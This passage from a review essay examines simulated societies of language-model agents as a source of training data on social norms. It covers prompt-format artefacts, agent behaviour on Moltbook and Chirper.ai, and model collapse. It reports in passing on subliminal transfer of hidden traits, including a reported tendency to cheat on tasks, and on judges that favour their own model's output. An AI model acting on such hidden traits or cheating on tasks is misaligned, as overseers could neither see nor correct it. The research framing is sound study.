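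The result depended partly on the network. In GPT-5.2, that share rose from 46% to 54% when agents started with slightly more like-minded neighbours, which was enough to change whether most interaction crossed camps.

The format of the persona mattered here too. When the October study rewrote GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points into prose, agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but chose the same person to reply to or repost in only 55% of decisions. The 55% figure is somewhat too low because it counts ordinary posts, which have no target, as mismatches. Still, agents with prose personas engaged more with the other camps, and the network ended up less divided, which a comparison of action types alone would have missed.

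For GPT-5.2, the team's two papers differ on which other settings matter. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five increased interaction within camps, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, only the increase in activity had a significant effect. The later study matched runs by random seed and corrected for multiple comparisons, which may explain some of the difference. These results illustrate Ye and colleagues' earlier warning that finding no significant effect does not establish robustness.

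### TRAILS

To make such checks systematic, Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a classification of what a researcher might vary. One part covers the design of the simulation, including the language model, the personas, the agents' beliefs and memory, the rules for who interacts with whom, any interventions, the structure of the environment, and the size and make-up of the population. The other part covers how the prompt presents a fixed design: its layout, the order of instructions, the wording, the form in which agents see past events, and the order of interactions.

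An accompanying audit card has five steps. The researcher states the claim, decides which changes are relevant to it and why, and sets the alternatives and the criteria for success before seeing results. She then reports how much the outcome changed and classifies the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. Under this scheme, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is sensitive to implementation, and the claim that echo chambers form is limited in scope because it holds only for some starting networks.

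A complete audit is not feasible because TRAILS has 13 dimensions, and three versions of each give about 1.6 million combinations. Varying one dimension at a time requires 27 versions of the simulation, or 3,240 runs if each version is run 30 times with each of four language models. At Larooij and Törnberg's estimate of $5 to $100 per run, that would cost between $16,000 and $324,000, and it would still miss effects that appear only when two dimensions change together. Ye and colleagues therefore advise researchers to start with the dimensions closest to the claim, try several alternatives along each, and use several families of language model before making claims about agents in general.

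### What this means for training data

A norm that appears when personas are written as paragraphs and disappears when they are written as bullet points is a property of the set-up. In the GPT-5.2 games, self-interested players cooperate 98% of the time when the persona is a paragraph and 23% of the time when it is in bullet points. Two developers who built training data from these games, each using a different layout, would teach their models opposite lessons about how self-interested people treat each other. Both sets of conversations might look sensible, and neither would contain any sign that the layout decided the outcome.

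Mixing the formats doesn't solve the problem. An even mix of paragraphs and bullet points would give about 61% cooperation, but that figure depends on the mix and is no better justified as a description of people than the figure for either format alone.

Developers could make better use of the formats as a filter, by presenting each situation in several layouts and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same. This needs no human data and would remove some of the arbitrary norms, but it would not remove stable errors. The layout barely affected DeepSeek V3.2, for example, though that model may still cooperate more or less often than people do. A model is also probably easiest to sway where it has no strong leaning, and people will be divided on some of those questions. The filter might discard them, and training on the remaining verdicts could then teach a model that people agree about nearly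 everything.

### People respond to framing too

Human behaviour also depends on presentation. In a 2004 experiment, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". About twice as many cooperated when it was called the "Community Game". A simulated society whose agents respond to such a change may therefore be more realistic than one whose agents ignore it.

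Ye and colleagues accept that every empirical method is sensitive to some changes in how it is set up, but note that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with this. They first check whether a change has a counterpart in human studies or social theory. Renaming a game has one, because human participants read the name, but switching a self-interested persona from bullet points to a table doesn't, because the layout reflects nothing about the person. An agent given this persona should therefore behave the same way in both layouts, and any difference beyond the tolerance is an artefact.

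When a simulation has a human counterpart, researchers can run the same two versions with people and compare the effects. The team reworded the game to describe the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, instead of cooperating or defecting. This raised cooperation by 19 points in GPT-5.2 and by 1 to 2 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation fell by 9 points, though that change was not significant. People may well respond to moral language, but the models' responses differ too much for all of them to match people's. Only an experiment giving people the same two texts would show which model comes closest.

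It isn't always clear which changes have a human counterpart. Ye and colleagues class the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant to whether echo chambers form, but real platforms differ in how many posts they show people. The layout of a persona means nothing to people, but the order of answers on a questionnaire can change what they choose, so reversing the 1-to-7 scale on which agents rate behaviour should be tested on people as well. The audit card has researchers decide which changes have a human counterpart before they see the results, because otherwise they could call a welcome effect framing and an unwelcome one an artefact.

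## Observations of AI agents interacting on public platforms

A simulated society behaves partly as its designer intends. On a few public platforms, however, agents post and reply to one another in settings that no researcher designed, and nobody has asked them to represent a particular population. Their behaviour shows which norms, if any, appear without a researcher building them in.

### How the platforms work

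Chirper.ai opened in April 2023. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), a person wrote a self-description for an account, and the platform's language model (at first ChatGPT) made all the account's decisions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) adds that each agent had a memory of its past actions and repeatedly chose its next one from a list that included posting, replying and following someone. That study covers 32,000 active agents and 7 million English posts.

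Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, resembles Reddit, with topic communities, comment threads and votes, but it is meant only for AI agents. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent usually runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions, which tell the agent to regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. The checklist has the agent read the feed and perhaps comment or post. The owner also shapes the agent's personality through a file called SOUL.md, which some agents can edit themselves (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026).

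Moltbook's homepage soon advertised more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Most seem never to have posted or commented. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) combined three copies of the platform's data and found 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents between January and mid-June. Such data contain what agents wrote, but not the private files and messages their owners gave them.

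### Whether agents correct one another

The first report, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), was encouraging. It examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, and counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "use", "run" or "should", and a comment as norm enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". By this measure, 18.4% of posts gave instructions, and these drew a higher proportion of norm-enforcing comments than other posts did, though most comments were neutral. The measure is very loose. "You should read this poem" counts as an instruction, and a comment agreeing that some practice is risky counts as enforcement. Discussions of computer security will often contain both kinds of word, so the pattern could appear even if no agent corrected another.

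In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had better data, covering 148,335 agents, a million posts and 3 million comments from Moltbook's first month. They grouped the posts in each of 189 communities by meaning and had a language model judge whether the most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. The model found a clear norm in at least one group in 130 of the communities. But this shows only that agents repeat certain kinds of post, which is at most a descriptive norm. In that month, 57% of all posts were short commands for mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens there.

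Some agents also complained about the flood of token posts. Feng, Huang and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, and classed 305 of them as complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some came from communities that the flood had not reached. This is the best evidence that agents on Moltbook express disapproval without a researcher asking for it. Still, there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 of the roughly 600,000 token posts. The complaints were also general remarks, and the study does not report whether any offending agent stopped.

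Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from a 40-day period and found no evidence that agents enforce community norms. Agents downvoted comments only 1,084 times. The ten accounts with the most content that an automatic classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. This partly contradicts the two earlier reports. Agents sometimes object in words, but they hardly ever use downvotes, the sanction the platform provides.

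Moltbook's instructions probably explain much of this, since voting was not a step in the platform's checklist until about March. When Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post merely because time had passed, posts per day fell by 48%. The same rewrite told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days of available data. Written rules also make it hard to tell where a norm came from. On 14 February, Moltbook's instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, so agents that complained about tokens after that date may have been repeating the rule.

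### Whether agents learn from the response

Two studies from February 2026 disagree about whether feedback changes what agents write. Feng, Huang and colleagues compared what 9,214 agents posted before and after their most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71% of the agents wrote posts less similar to their profile descriptions, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers attribute this change to the upvotes. But they also found that similarity generally declined over agents' first week. Joining the token craze after the most upvoted post would also produce the same fall.

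Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a control. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the best and worst received, and measured how the agent's next ten posts moved in relation to each:

net progress = change in distance from the worst received − change in distance from the best received.

If an agent moves 0.02 further from its unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to its popular ones, its net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. The researchers calculated net progress with the real votes, then again with the votes shuffled among the posts. Across 290,251 posts, the two sets of results were almost the same, and both centred on zero. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more similar to it either.

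The shuffled comparison makes this the stronger study, but it provides little evidence about whether agents *can* learn from disapproval. More than half of Moltbook posts received no upvotes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that votes hardly correlated with a post's length or links, so there may have been little to learn. Until March, the checklist did not tell agents to look at replies to their own posts. Researchers also disagree about whether the agents remember earlier sessions. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the platform's features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say agents have none. In NormGym, where a visible mark followed every violation, models did revise their idea of the rule after their own mistakes.

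### Whether shared conventions last

Small groups of agents in the naming game soon settle on a common word, but Moltbook's much larger population showed little sign of common reference points in its first two weeks. Li, Li and Zhou posted 45 requests for agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. The platform's average content soon stabilized, but individual posts did not become more alike, and the most influential agents changed from day to day.

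Lai and colleagues found a different result when they followed 30,076 regularly active agents over several months. From week to week, each agent's output became less varied, slightly more similar to that of other agents, and a little less similar to a sample of human writing on Reddit. The two findings are compatible if the change is too slow to show in two weeks.

Agents can grow more similar without forming a norm. They may write alike only because they run on similar models, with no expectation about how others should write. A community can also have a distinctive style without teaching it to anyone. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which uses 100 days of data, attributes the differences in language between communities to agents gathering where the style already suits them.

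### Replies and votes compared with human platforms

AI agents on public platforms resemble human users in some overall statistics, but these are weak evidence about norms because many simple processes produce the same patterns. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzes more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. It reports that a few agents and posts account for much of the activity and attention, and that interest in a post fades over time, as on human platforms. Unlike on human platforms, upvotes grew less than proportionally with the size of a discussion. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) describes networks on Chirper.ai that resemble human ones.

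The differences are much larger in individual exchanges. Zerhoudi and colleagues set Moltbook's figures beside those from earlier research on people:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Reply links that go both ways | 3.3% | 30–60% |
| Commented threads in which the original author takes part | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

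In 86% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Posts that received comments got their first after a median of 55 seconds. The human figures come from studies that used different samples and definitions, but differences this large would probably remain in a better comparison.

Agents also quarrel less than people do. Feng, Huang and colleagues found much less personal hostility in agents' comments than in comments on Reddit, and most hostile comments got no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues report disagreement in only 0.01% of the pairs of messages they classified. That is hard to believe, since Feng, Huang and colleagues found hostility in 3.6% of comments even under posts that weren't hostile. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an existing classifier trained on human arguments, which probably missed most of the disagreement, but agents that rarely argue will still give little evidence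 of what their norms are.

### Who is writing

All these results depend on the posts coming from agents, but an unknown share did not, or came from agents that a person had told what to say. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found the platform's database open to anyone in its first week. The platform's 1.5 million claimed agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and people could post directly as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed the check on agents to run large spam campaigns.

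By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could have opened many of them. Ning Li also found four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in a two-week dataset. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script controlled them. Two of the four also wrote 18% of the comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data. A few operators can therefore distort any average over comments.

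Ning Li tried to separate human influence from agent behaviour by looking at when agents post. An agent that follows its checklist should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1). The other 29.9% were unclear. More than 80% of all authors had posted too little to classify.

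The method is likely to overstate human influence. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, but its owner once switches the computer off for a day, so that the gaps are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours. The standard deviation is 9.6 hours and the mean is 8.8, so the agent scores their ratio, 1.09, and counts as human-influenced. Even without interruptions, an agent that decides independently at each check-in whether to post, with probability *p*, has an expected score of √(1 − *p*). To score below 0.5, it must post at more than three quarters of its check-ins. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents they examined, including one that acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person to have been typing the messages. The method can also miss human influence, because someone who schedules prewritten posts every four hours would be classified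 as autonomous.

As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the theory, but an attentive owner will reconnect an agent quickly whether or not the owner writes its posts. Li also explains the high share of agents with regular timing over the first four days by saying they needed no reconnection, which contradicts the test's premise that owners had to reconnect them.

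Li's best-known finding is that none of six widely reported phenomena, including a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account. However, only four of the six accounts that started them had a usable score. Since 15.3% of accounts were classed as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts after the shutdown, which is better evidence of human involvement, although they could also have declined because a fad passed.

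Lai and colleagues asked owners directly, interviewing 11 and surveying 53, mostly to learn why some agents stayed original. Owners of the more varied agents valued novelty, supplied wide-ranging material and changed it when the output became repetitive. So part of the variety on Moltbook comes from people. However, the researchers chose the surveyed owners, and some of those they interviewed, for their unusual agents, so we can't estimate from their answers what share of all posts people steer.

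Chirper.ai has less of this problem because each account's owner wrote a description and the platform's own model then ran the account. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, 4,805 of the agents had no description, so researchers can estimate how much the descriptions matter.

### From public platforms to simulated societies

Moltbook is good evidence of how populations of AI agents behave under its software, instructions and owners. It can't establish whether a carefully built simulation would match people, because its agents weren't sampled to represent any human population. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 62% of the agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology. A society with personas from real interviews might match people much better, but human-looking activity statistics on Moltbook would not validate that society. To learn whether the agents'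 disapproval resembles people's, researchers would have to show the same posts to people and compare the reactions.

The rarity of objections from Moltbook's agents also matters more for some training methods than for others. Stable Alignment asks neighbouring agents to rate every draft, so it doesn't need them to object unprompted. A developer who expects many agents to start enforcing norms simply by interacting has less reason for confidence, since millions of interactions on Moltbook produced very little enforcement. Training on the raw record would be worse still, because it contains hundreds of thousands of token posts and hardly any objections to them. Such posts may reach future training data whether or not anyone intends it, a risk that *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) has begun to test.

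## Experiments and theory on models trained on model output

The evidence so far concerns how well agents resemble people before anyone trains on them. Training adds another risk. If a model learns from a society of language models and then helps generate the next one, a difference between agents and people can grow with every round. Computer scientists have studied such loops since about 2023, but mostly with encyclopaedia text, images and chat replies. Only a few studies have tracked opinions or values.

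### How model collapse happens

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of variety, when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it to three kinds of error:

- Sampling: a finite dataset leaves out some rare content by chance.
- Limited expressiveness: the model cannot represent the data exactly, as when it fits a single peak to data that have two.
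- Imperfect training: the procedure misses the best fit even with unlimited data.

Each model builds on the previous model's errors, so the errors accumulate. The models first lose rare content, a stage called early collapse. In late collapse, their output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. For later models trained on no real articles, it was 20 to 28 points higher. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in each round, performance worsened only slightly.

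Later models wrote more text that was easy for the first model to predict, but they also wrote some that the first model would never have produced. Unusual output is therefore not evidence that rare human content has survived. Some of Kumagae and Kaneko's unusual simulated survey respondents likewise resembled no real person.

### A view held by one person in ten

Sampling error can change how common a norm appears from one model to the next. Suppose 10% of people think it is fine to save a place in a queue for someone who is still on the way. A model trained on 100 statements, ten of which express this view, learns the proportion exactly. It then generates 100 statements to train the next model. By chance, only seven of them might express the view, so the next model would learn a proportion of 7%.

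A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen statements disagree, *H* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the view's share. It starts at 0.18. With *N* statements per round, the next share has the same expected value but a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, and this variance comes off the expected diversity:

expected *H* in the next round = (1 − 1/*N*) · *H*.

With 100 statements per round, expected diversity falls by 1% each round, to 0.163 after ten rounds and 0.066 after a hundred. If no statement in a round expresses the minority view, it disappears permanently, because no later model can learn it. If every statement expresses it, the majority view disappears instead. One of the two must eventually happen. The minority view's average share over many repetitions stays at 10%, so it takes over in 10% of them and disappears in the other 90%. Shumailov and colleagues give the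 general rule that an item with probability *q* eventually disappears with probability 1 − *q*.

Geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants from a population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the loss of rare words in language models to this drift. Drift is slow in large populations, and *Population genetics* (2024) gives an example in which variation takes 28 million years to halve. With 10,000 statements per round instead of 100, the diversity of views on saved places would halve after about 6,900 rounds instead of 69.

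A large training set can still lose diversity, because the loss depends on how many statements address the same question. Stable Alignment's 169,000 samples came from 9,662 questions, or about 17 per question. With 17 statements per question in each round, diversity would halve in 11 rounds. This estimate overstates the danger, because a model also learns about one question from others, and Liu and colleagues trained for only one round.

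If people write ten of the 100 statements in every round, the view's expected share moves a tenth of the way back to 10% each time, and expected diversity settles at about 95% of its original level. If the view vanishes by chance, it has a 65% chance of returning in the next round (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The human statements have to be new each time, because a developer who reused the same ten every round would have a 35% chance of having picked a set without the view.

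It also matters who writes the human data. If only 5% of the contributors accept saved places, the average share moves to 5%, whatever the original data contained, so the human tenth of the data determines the long-run average. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a theoretical study of models repeatedly trained on a mixture of human and generated data, also warns that recursive training can propagate bias in the human part.

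### When agents revise towards approval

Unlike chance, ratings favour the majority view. Agents in a society like Stable Alignment's revise their answers to earn higher ratings, and most raters will hold that view. Suppose that in each round the agents turn one in five statements of the minority view into the majority view. The minority view's expected share then falls from 10% to 8%, to 6.4%, and to about 1% after ten rounds. By then the view has disappeared in about two thirds of repetitions, compared with less than a fifth under chance alone. Generating more statements would slow the random losses but not this decline in the expected share.

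Human statements keep the view alive without restoring its share. If people write a fraction *h* of each round's statements and the agents revise only the rest, the expected share settles where

*p* = 0.8 · (1 − *h*) · *p* + 0.1 · *h*, so *p* = 0.1*h* / (0.2 + 0.8*h*).

| How each round's 100 statements arise | The view's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| The model writes all of them | 0% in nine cases out of ten, otherwise 100% |
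| People write 10 | Varies around 10% |
| The model writes all, and agents revise | 0% |
| People write 10, and agents revise the rest | About 3.6% on average |

People would have to write about 64 of the 100 statements to keep the share at 9%, which would leave little of the saving that attracted developers to simulation.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a more general version of this result. A model that repeatedly retrains on its own high-reward outputs converges on those with the highest reward, and the probability of all others goes to zero. This is desirable when the reward identifies correct answers, but when it reflects what most people like, even a view held by 49% of people disappears.

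### How much human data helps

Developers usually keep their human data, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if generated data are added to the real data instead of replacing them.

Suppose the developer in the queue example keeps the 100 original human statements, adds 100 generated ones in each round and trains on the whole pool. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so its chance errors matter less, and expected diversity never falls more than 0.7% below its starting level. But accumulation protects much less against revision. If the agents still convert one in five minority statements before adding them, the minority view's share of the pool falls to 6.6% after ten rounds and 4.3% after a hundred.

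Training on an ever larger pool also takes more compute each time. Training every model on a fixed-size sample from the pool takes less. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reports that earlier research on this method found a slow decline, while *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the error levelling off. Both can be right if the decline eventually stops. The second paper adds that long-term robustness may require fresh human data in every round.

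Some theoretical results sound much worse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The results conflict partly because papers define "model collapse" differently. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions in use and objects that many well-known studies assume developers delete all earlier data after each round. Under one definition, a model collapses if its error grows without limit. Under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), it collapses if it does much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Adding human data can prevent the first kind of collapse without preventing the second.

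Even a model that could write fluent, accurate text indefinitely might not represent norms well enough, because it could still reduce a view's share from 10% to 3.6%.

How much generated text a model can train on before its output gets worse depends on the data. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations in which small models trained on a growing pool of human and generated posts. With one dataset of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added posts were generated. They fell further at an eighth and a quarter, and about equally far at any share of a half or more. They fell less with some other datasets.

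When the researchers mixed tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, the properties of the human data from one source had little effect on what the models wrote for another. Only 3 of 21 significant effects crossed between sources. If norms behave similarly, new human opinions about queues may do little to preserve the range of opinion about, say, borrowing money from friends.

Other remedies change which data the model learns from. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence, because these are more likely to come from a machine. Models trained this way tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse begins. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the usual remedies require a developer to control the training loop, know which model wrote the text, or have correct labels. The designer of a simulated society meets the first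 two conditions but lacks correct labels. For norms, these would be records of what people approve of, which the designer built the society to avoid collecting.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several language models can keep a simulated society diverse only if the models differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured how close two answers were in meaning on a scale where identical answers score 1. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success. The researchers warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

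Some of that similarity comes from shared subject matter, since two answers about time resemble each other partly because both are about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range for answers from different models. Still, pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some real convergence remains.

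Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But neither team gave people the same task, and people may often make that comparison too. Rewording the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity, so a designer can probably get more varied agents without retraining the models.

When a simulated society rates behaviour, shared errors matter more than shared metaphors. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* ratings is only as reliable as the average from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.3, the average from a hundred agents is about as reliable as the average from three independent raters.

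Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgements for each item and compared them with models' ratings. The models' ratings matched people's less well for answers that were of similar overall quality but divided the annotators. This result doesn't depend on the disputed similarity measure. It is worrying for norms because it suggests that rating agents are least reliable where people disagree.

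### Judges that prefer their own output, and hidden traits

Raters can also favour text because of which model wrote it. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), large models generated training data for smaller student models and then judged the results. Most judges strongly preferred students trained on the judge's own output, and the bias was greater for smaller students. The paper suggests that small models pick up mainly superficial features, such as format, which the judge then recognises. Agents in a simulated society might therefore rate an answer highly because it resembles their own writing. A student trained on those ratings would learn the style, and a judge from the same model family would rate its values as improved.

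Training data can also pass on traits that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They prompted a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student answered "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. If agents' preferences are passed on in this way, reading the training data would not reveal them.

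The effect is easily disrupted, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak when the added set was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After one round of training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, a student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in 0.9% when they gave it a different name.

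Later results make the effect harder to dismiss. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour can transfer, including a tendency to cheat on tasks, but agrees that the effect is sensitive to the set-up. The most relevant experiment for a society of raters is in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), where the hidden signal lies in a judge's choices. A judge biased towards an animal chose between answers, and a model trained on those choices came to prefer that animal more. Reversing the choices had the opposite effect. In some cases a second round strengthened the preference, though the results were inconsistent between animals. A judge's leaning on a moral question might pass to the trained model in the same way.

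### Leaving the trained model out of the society

Stable Alignment sensibly guards against collapse by keeping LLaMA 7B out of the society. The model does not train on its own text, so its mistakes don't become its training data. This probably also limits subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues found only between models built on the same base. That protection may be incomplete, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between different models when the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. A simulated society normally passes on only text and ratings, which contain less information than those probabilities.

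*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) concludes that data new to a model can improve it even if another model generated them, while repeated training on the same data does harm. For example, LLaMA could learn things from GPT-4 that were missing from its own training. But these could include mistaken beliefs about people, which would be as new to LLaMA as correct ones.

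The precaution also leaves several connections in place. By default, Liu and colleagues started from Alpaca, which had learned from 52,000 examples written by GPT-3, so the student had already learned from a model in the same OpenAI family as its raters. This link seems to have mattered little. When the researchers trained LLaMA directly, without the GPT-3 examples, it scored 7.30 on the main test instead of 7.35.

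A more serious connection is the public text that all these models learned from. If that text makes saved places seem more acceptable than most people find them, LLaMA will probably share the agents' error, and leaving LLaMA out of the society cannot correct it. Stable Alignment's diversity check would not detect the error either, because it measured the range of verbs and objects in the instructions, and the answers to very varied instructions can still all express one opinion.

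The exclusion also lasts only one round. If a developer uses the trained model as an agent in the next society, or if its answers reach the web and then the training data of future agents, its output influences the data used to train later models.

### Opinions and values over repeated rounds

There is much less evidence that repeated training affects opinions than that it affects language quality. In the clearest experiment, Kovač and colleagues sorted tweets by US senators into left-wing and right-wing, mixed the two in five proportions, and started a chain of training from each mixture. A larger language model scored the political lean of the results.

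Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common, and tweets from both extremes became rarer. A strong average lean to either side weakened, a moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean became left-wing. So repeated training can both remove strong opinions and shift the balance between the remaining ones. For norms, this might mean losing the views of the people who object most strongly, though senators' tweets are hardly typical of how people talk about everyday behaviour.

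Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) tested whether a trait grows when a model trains on its own output. They gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, and repeated the training for several rounds. A trait counted as amplified if another model's rating of it rose at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth round or later.

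When each round trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous round's output, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. Amplification was also fragile, since optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded when it learned from 26. Models with amplified traits often wrote incoherently, so a developer would probably notice.

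Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the researchers continued training the same model, treating the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. Traits grew reliably, with less damage to coherence, but mostly stopped growing if every round started from the original model. This setup favours the trait by design, since the preferred answers always come from the model that has more of it. A simulated society could favour a trait by accident if its agents prefer answers that resemble their own. Restarting from the original model each round looks like an easy safeguard.

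Bias can grow while a model still seems to work normally. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 professional biographies and then on five rounds of biographies it had completed itself. They asked it to identify each person's occupation and measured how much its success depended on gender. On their scale, the gender gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test only fell from 42.1% to 42.0%. After five rounds the gap was 19.4.

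By then the knowledge score had fallen to 32%, so the later increase in bias came with a visible drop in performance. The researchers also cite improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's generated text, which becomes easier to predict as it loses variety. When the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5. The early warning is plausible, but this is one very small model, and its measures of bias did not all rise.

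Roe and colleagues also cite a study by Ze Wang and colleagues in which political bias grew over repeated rounds of training GPT-2. These experiments measured political lean, personality and stereotypes. None compared a model's approval of particular behaviour with people's after each round. Existing norm surveys would make that fairly easy. Researchers could run several rounds of a simulated society, ask the trained model the survey questions after each, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of people's answers. Running one version with fresh human data and another with a single agent would show what causes any drift.

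### Can feedback make repeated training safe?

Defenders of training on generated data point out that most collapse experiments feed output straight back into training, whereas a sensible developer checks it first. For example, a model can write a thousand programs, train only on the ones that pass their tests, and learn to do something it could not do reliably before. *SynthSentry* summarises research in which such checking restored the usual gains from more data.

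In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the model generates many new questions each round, and the method selects those that target its current weaknesses. A trusted labeller then supplies the answers, and the next model starts from the same base model and trains on all the checked data so far. This design could suit norms, with agents inventing the situations and people giving the verdicts. Tang and colleagues' later simulator divided the work similarly, but an aligned model gave the verdicts instead of people.

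The labeling method would have to preserve disagreement among the people. Majority voting is good for removing mistakes from factual labels, but when the labels record norms, it makes minority views much rarer. If one randomly chosen person judges each situation, a view held by 10% of people will appear in about 10% of the labels. If five people vote and the majority decides, it will appear in only 0.9% of them.

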